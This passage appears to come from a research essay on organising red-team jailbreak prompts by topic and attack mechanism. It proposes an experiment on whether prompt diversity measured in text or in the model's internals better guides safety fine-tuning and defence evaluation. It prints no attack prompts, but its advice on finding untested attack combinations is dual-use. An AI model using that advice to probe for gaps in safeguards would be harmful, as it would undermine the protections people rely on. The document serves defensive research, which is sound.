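A red team could keep collecting prompts across many topics, languages and phrasings, then use internal measures to find duplicates and gaps. This seems better than full replacement because it keeps the information that text provides and doesn't require the internal measure to be complete. Wei, Zhang and colleagues propose using coverage to decide which prompts to test first. Zhou and colleagues propose the same and also suggest using coverage to remove redundant tests.

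To find duplicates, the team could group the successful prompts on each topic by mechanism and send a few from each group to human reviewers. It should group them cautiously, because treating two mechanisms as one can hide a weakness, while missing a duplicate only adds some review work. A reasonable rule would be to group prompts together only if several internal measures indicate that they share a mechanism.

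The team should probably keep the duplicates as training data. A model trained on one wording of an attack may learn to refuse only that wording, whereas training on 100 wordings with the same mechanism should push it to learn something they have in common. The best set for training may therefore contain many more prompts per mechanism than the best set for listing weaknesses.

To find gaps, the team could arrange its prompts in a grid of topics and mechanisms. With 10 topics and 5 mechanisms, the grid has 50 cells. A set of 1,000 prompts might include every topic and every mechanism but fill only 20 of the cells. An empty cell could be a combination that the model resists or one that nobody has tried, and the team would need more attempts to find out which.

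Successful attacks that none of the team's edits can stop deserve particular attention, since they may use a mechanism missing from the grid. When the internal measure can't separate these attacks, the team can reasonably use differences in their wording to decide which ones to examine first.

### An experiment to compare the two

The most direct way to decide between text and internal diversity is to use each to choose training data, then see which choice protects a model better against unfamiliar attacks:

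1. Collect successful prompts from ten attack families against one open model, using the same harmful requests for each family, and set three families aside.
2. From the other seven, choose four sets of 500 prompts: one at random, one for text diversity, one for internal diversity, and one for both. Match the sets for topic, prompt length and the harmfulness of the replies.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on each set, with the same refusals and the same harmless examples.
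4. Attack each copy with the three held-out families.
5. Repeat the experiment with different families held out and with several versions of each set.

The held-out families must use different techniques from the training families, not just different templates. The attacker should also write new prompts against each trained copy, because old prompts may fail after almost any fine-tuning, which would make all the sets look better than they are. The researchers should compare the copies at the same rate of refusing harmless requests. Otherwise, a set could score better by making the model refuse more of everything.

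Detecting a modest effect would require a lot of data. If two copies of a model each face 300 attacks, and 30% succeed against one and 25% against the other, the difference could easily be due to chance. Prompts from the same family also tend to succeed or fail together, so adding new families would help more than adding prompts to existing ones.

If the set chosen for internal diversity gave the best protection, that would support replacing text diversity, at least for choosing training data. If the combined set did best, the red team should use both. If the random set did as well as the others, neither measure would be worth the effort for sets of that size.

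A fifth set could test the idea behind internal diversity more directly, using 500 prompts with very different wording that all exploit one mechanism. If training on this set protected the model against held-out families that exploit the same mechanism, but not against those that exploit others, it would be good evidence that the mechanism determines how far the training generalises. If the training protected equally well against both, knowing the mechanism would matter much less for choosing training data.

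Red teams that want to evaluate defences could run a version that needs less compute because it involves no training. They would rank a dozen existing defences by how well they stop each set of prompts, then rank them again on the held-out attack families. The most useful set for evaluation would be the one whose ranking came closest to the held-out ranking.
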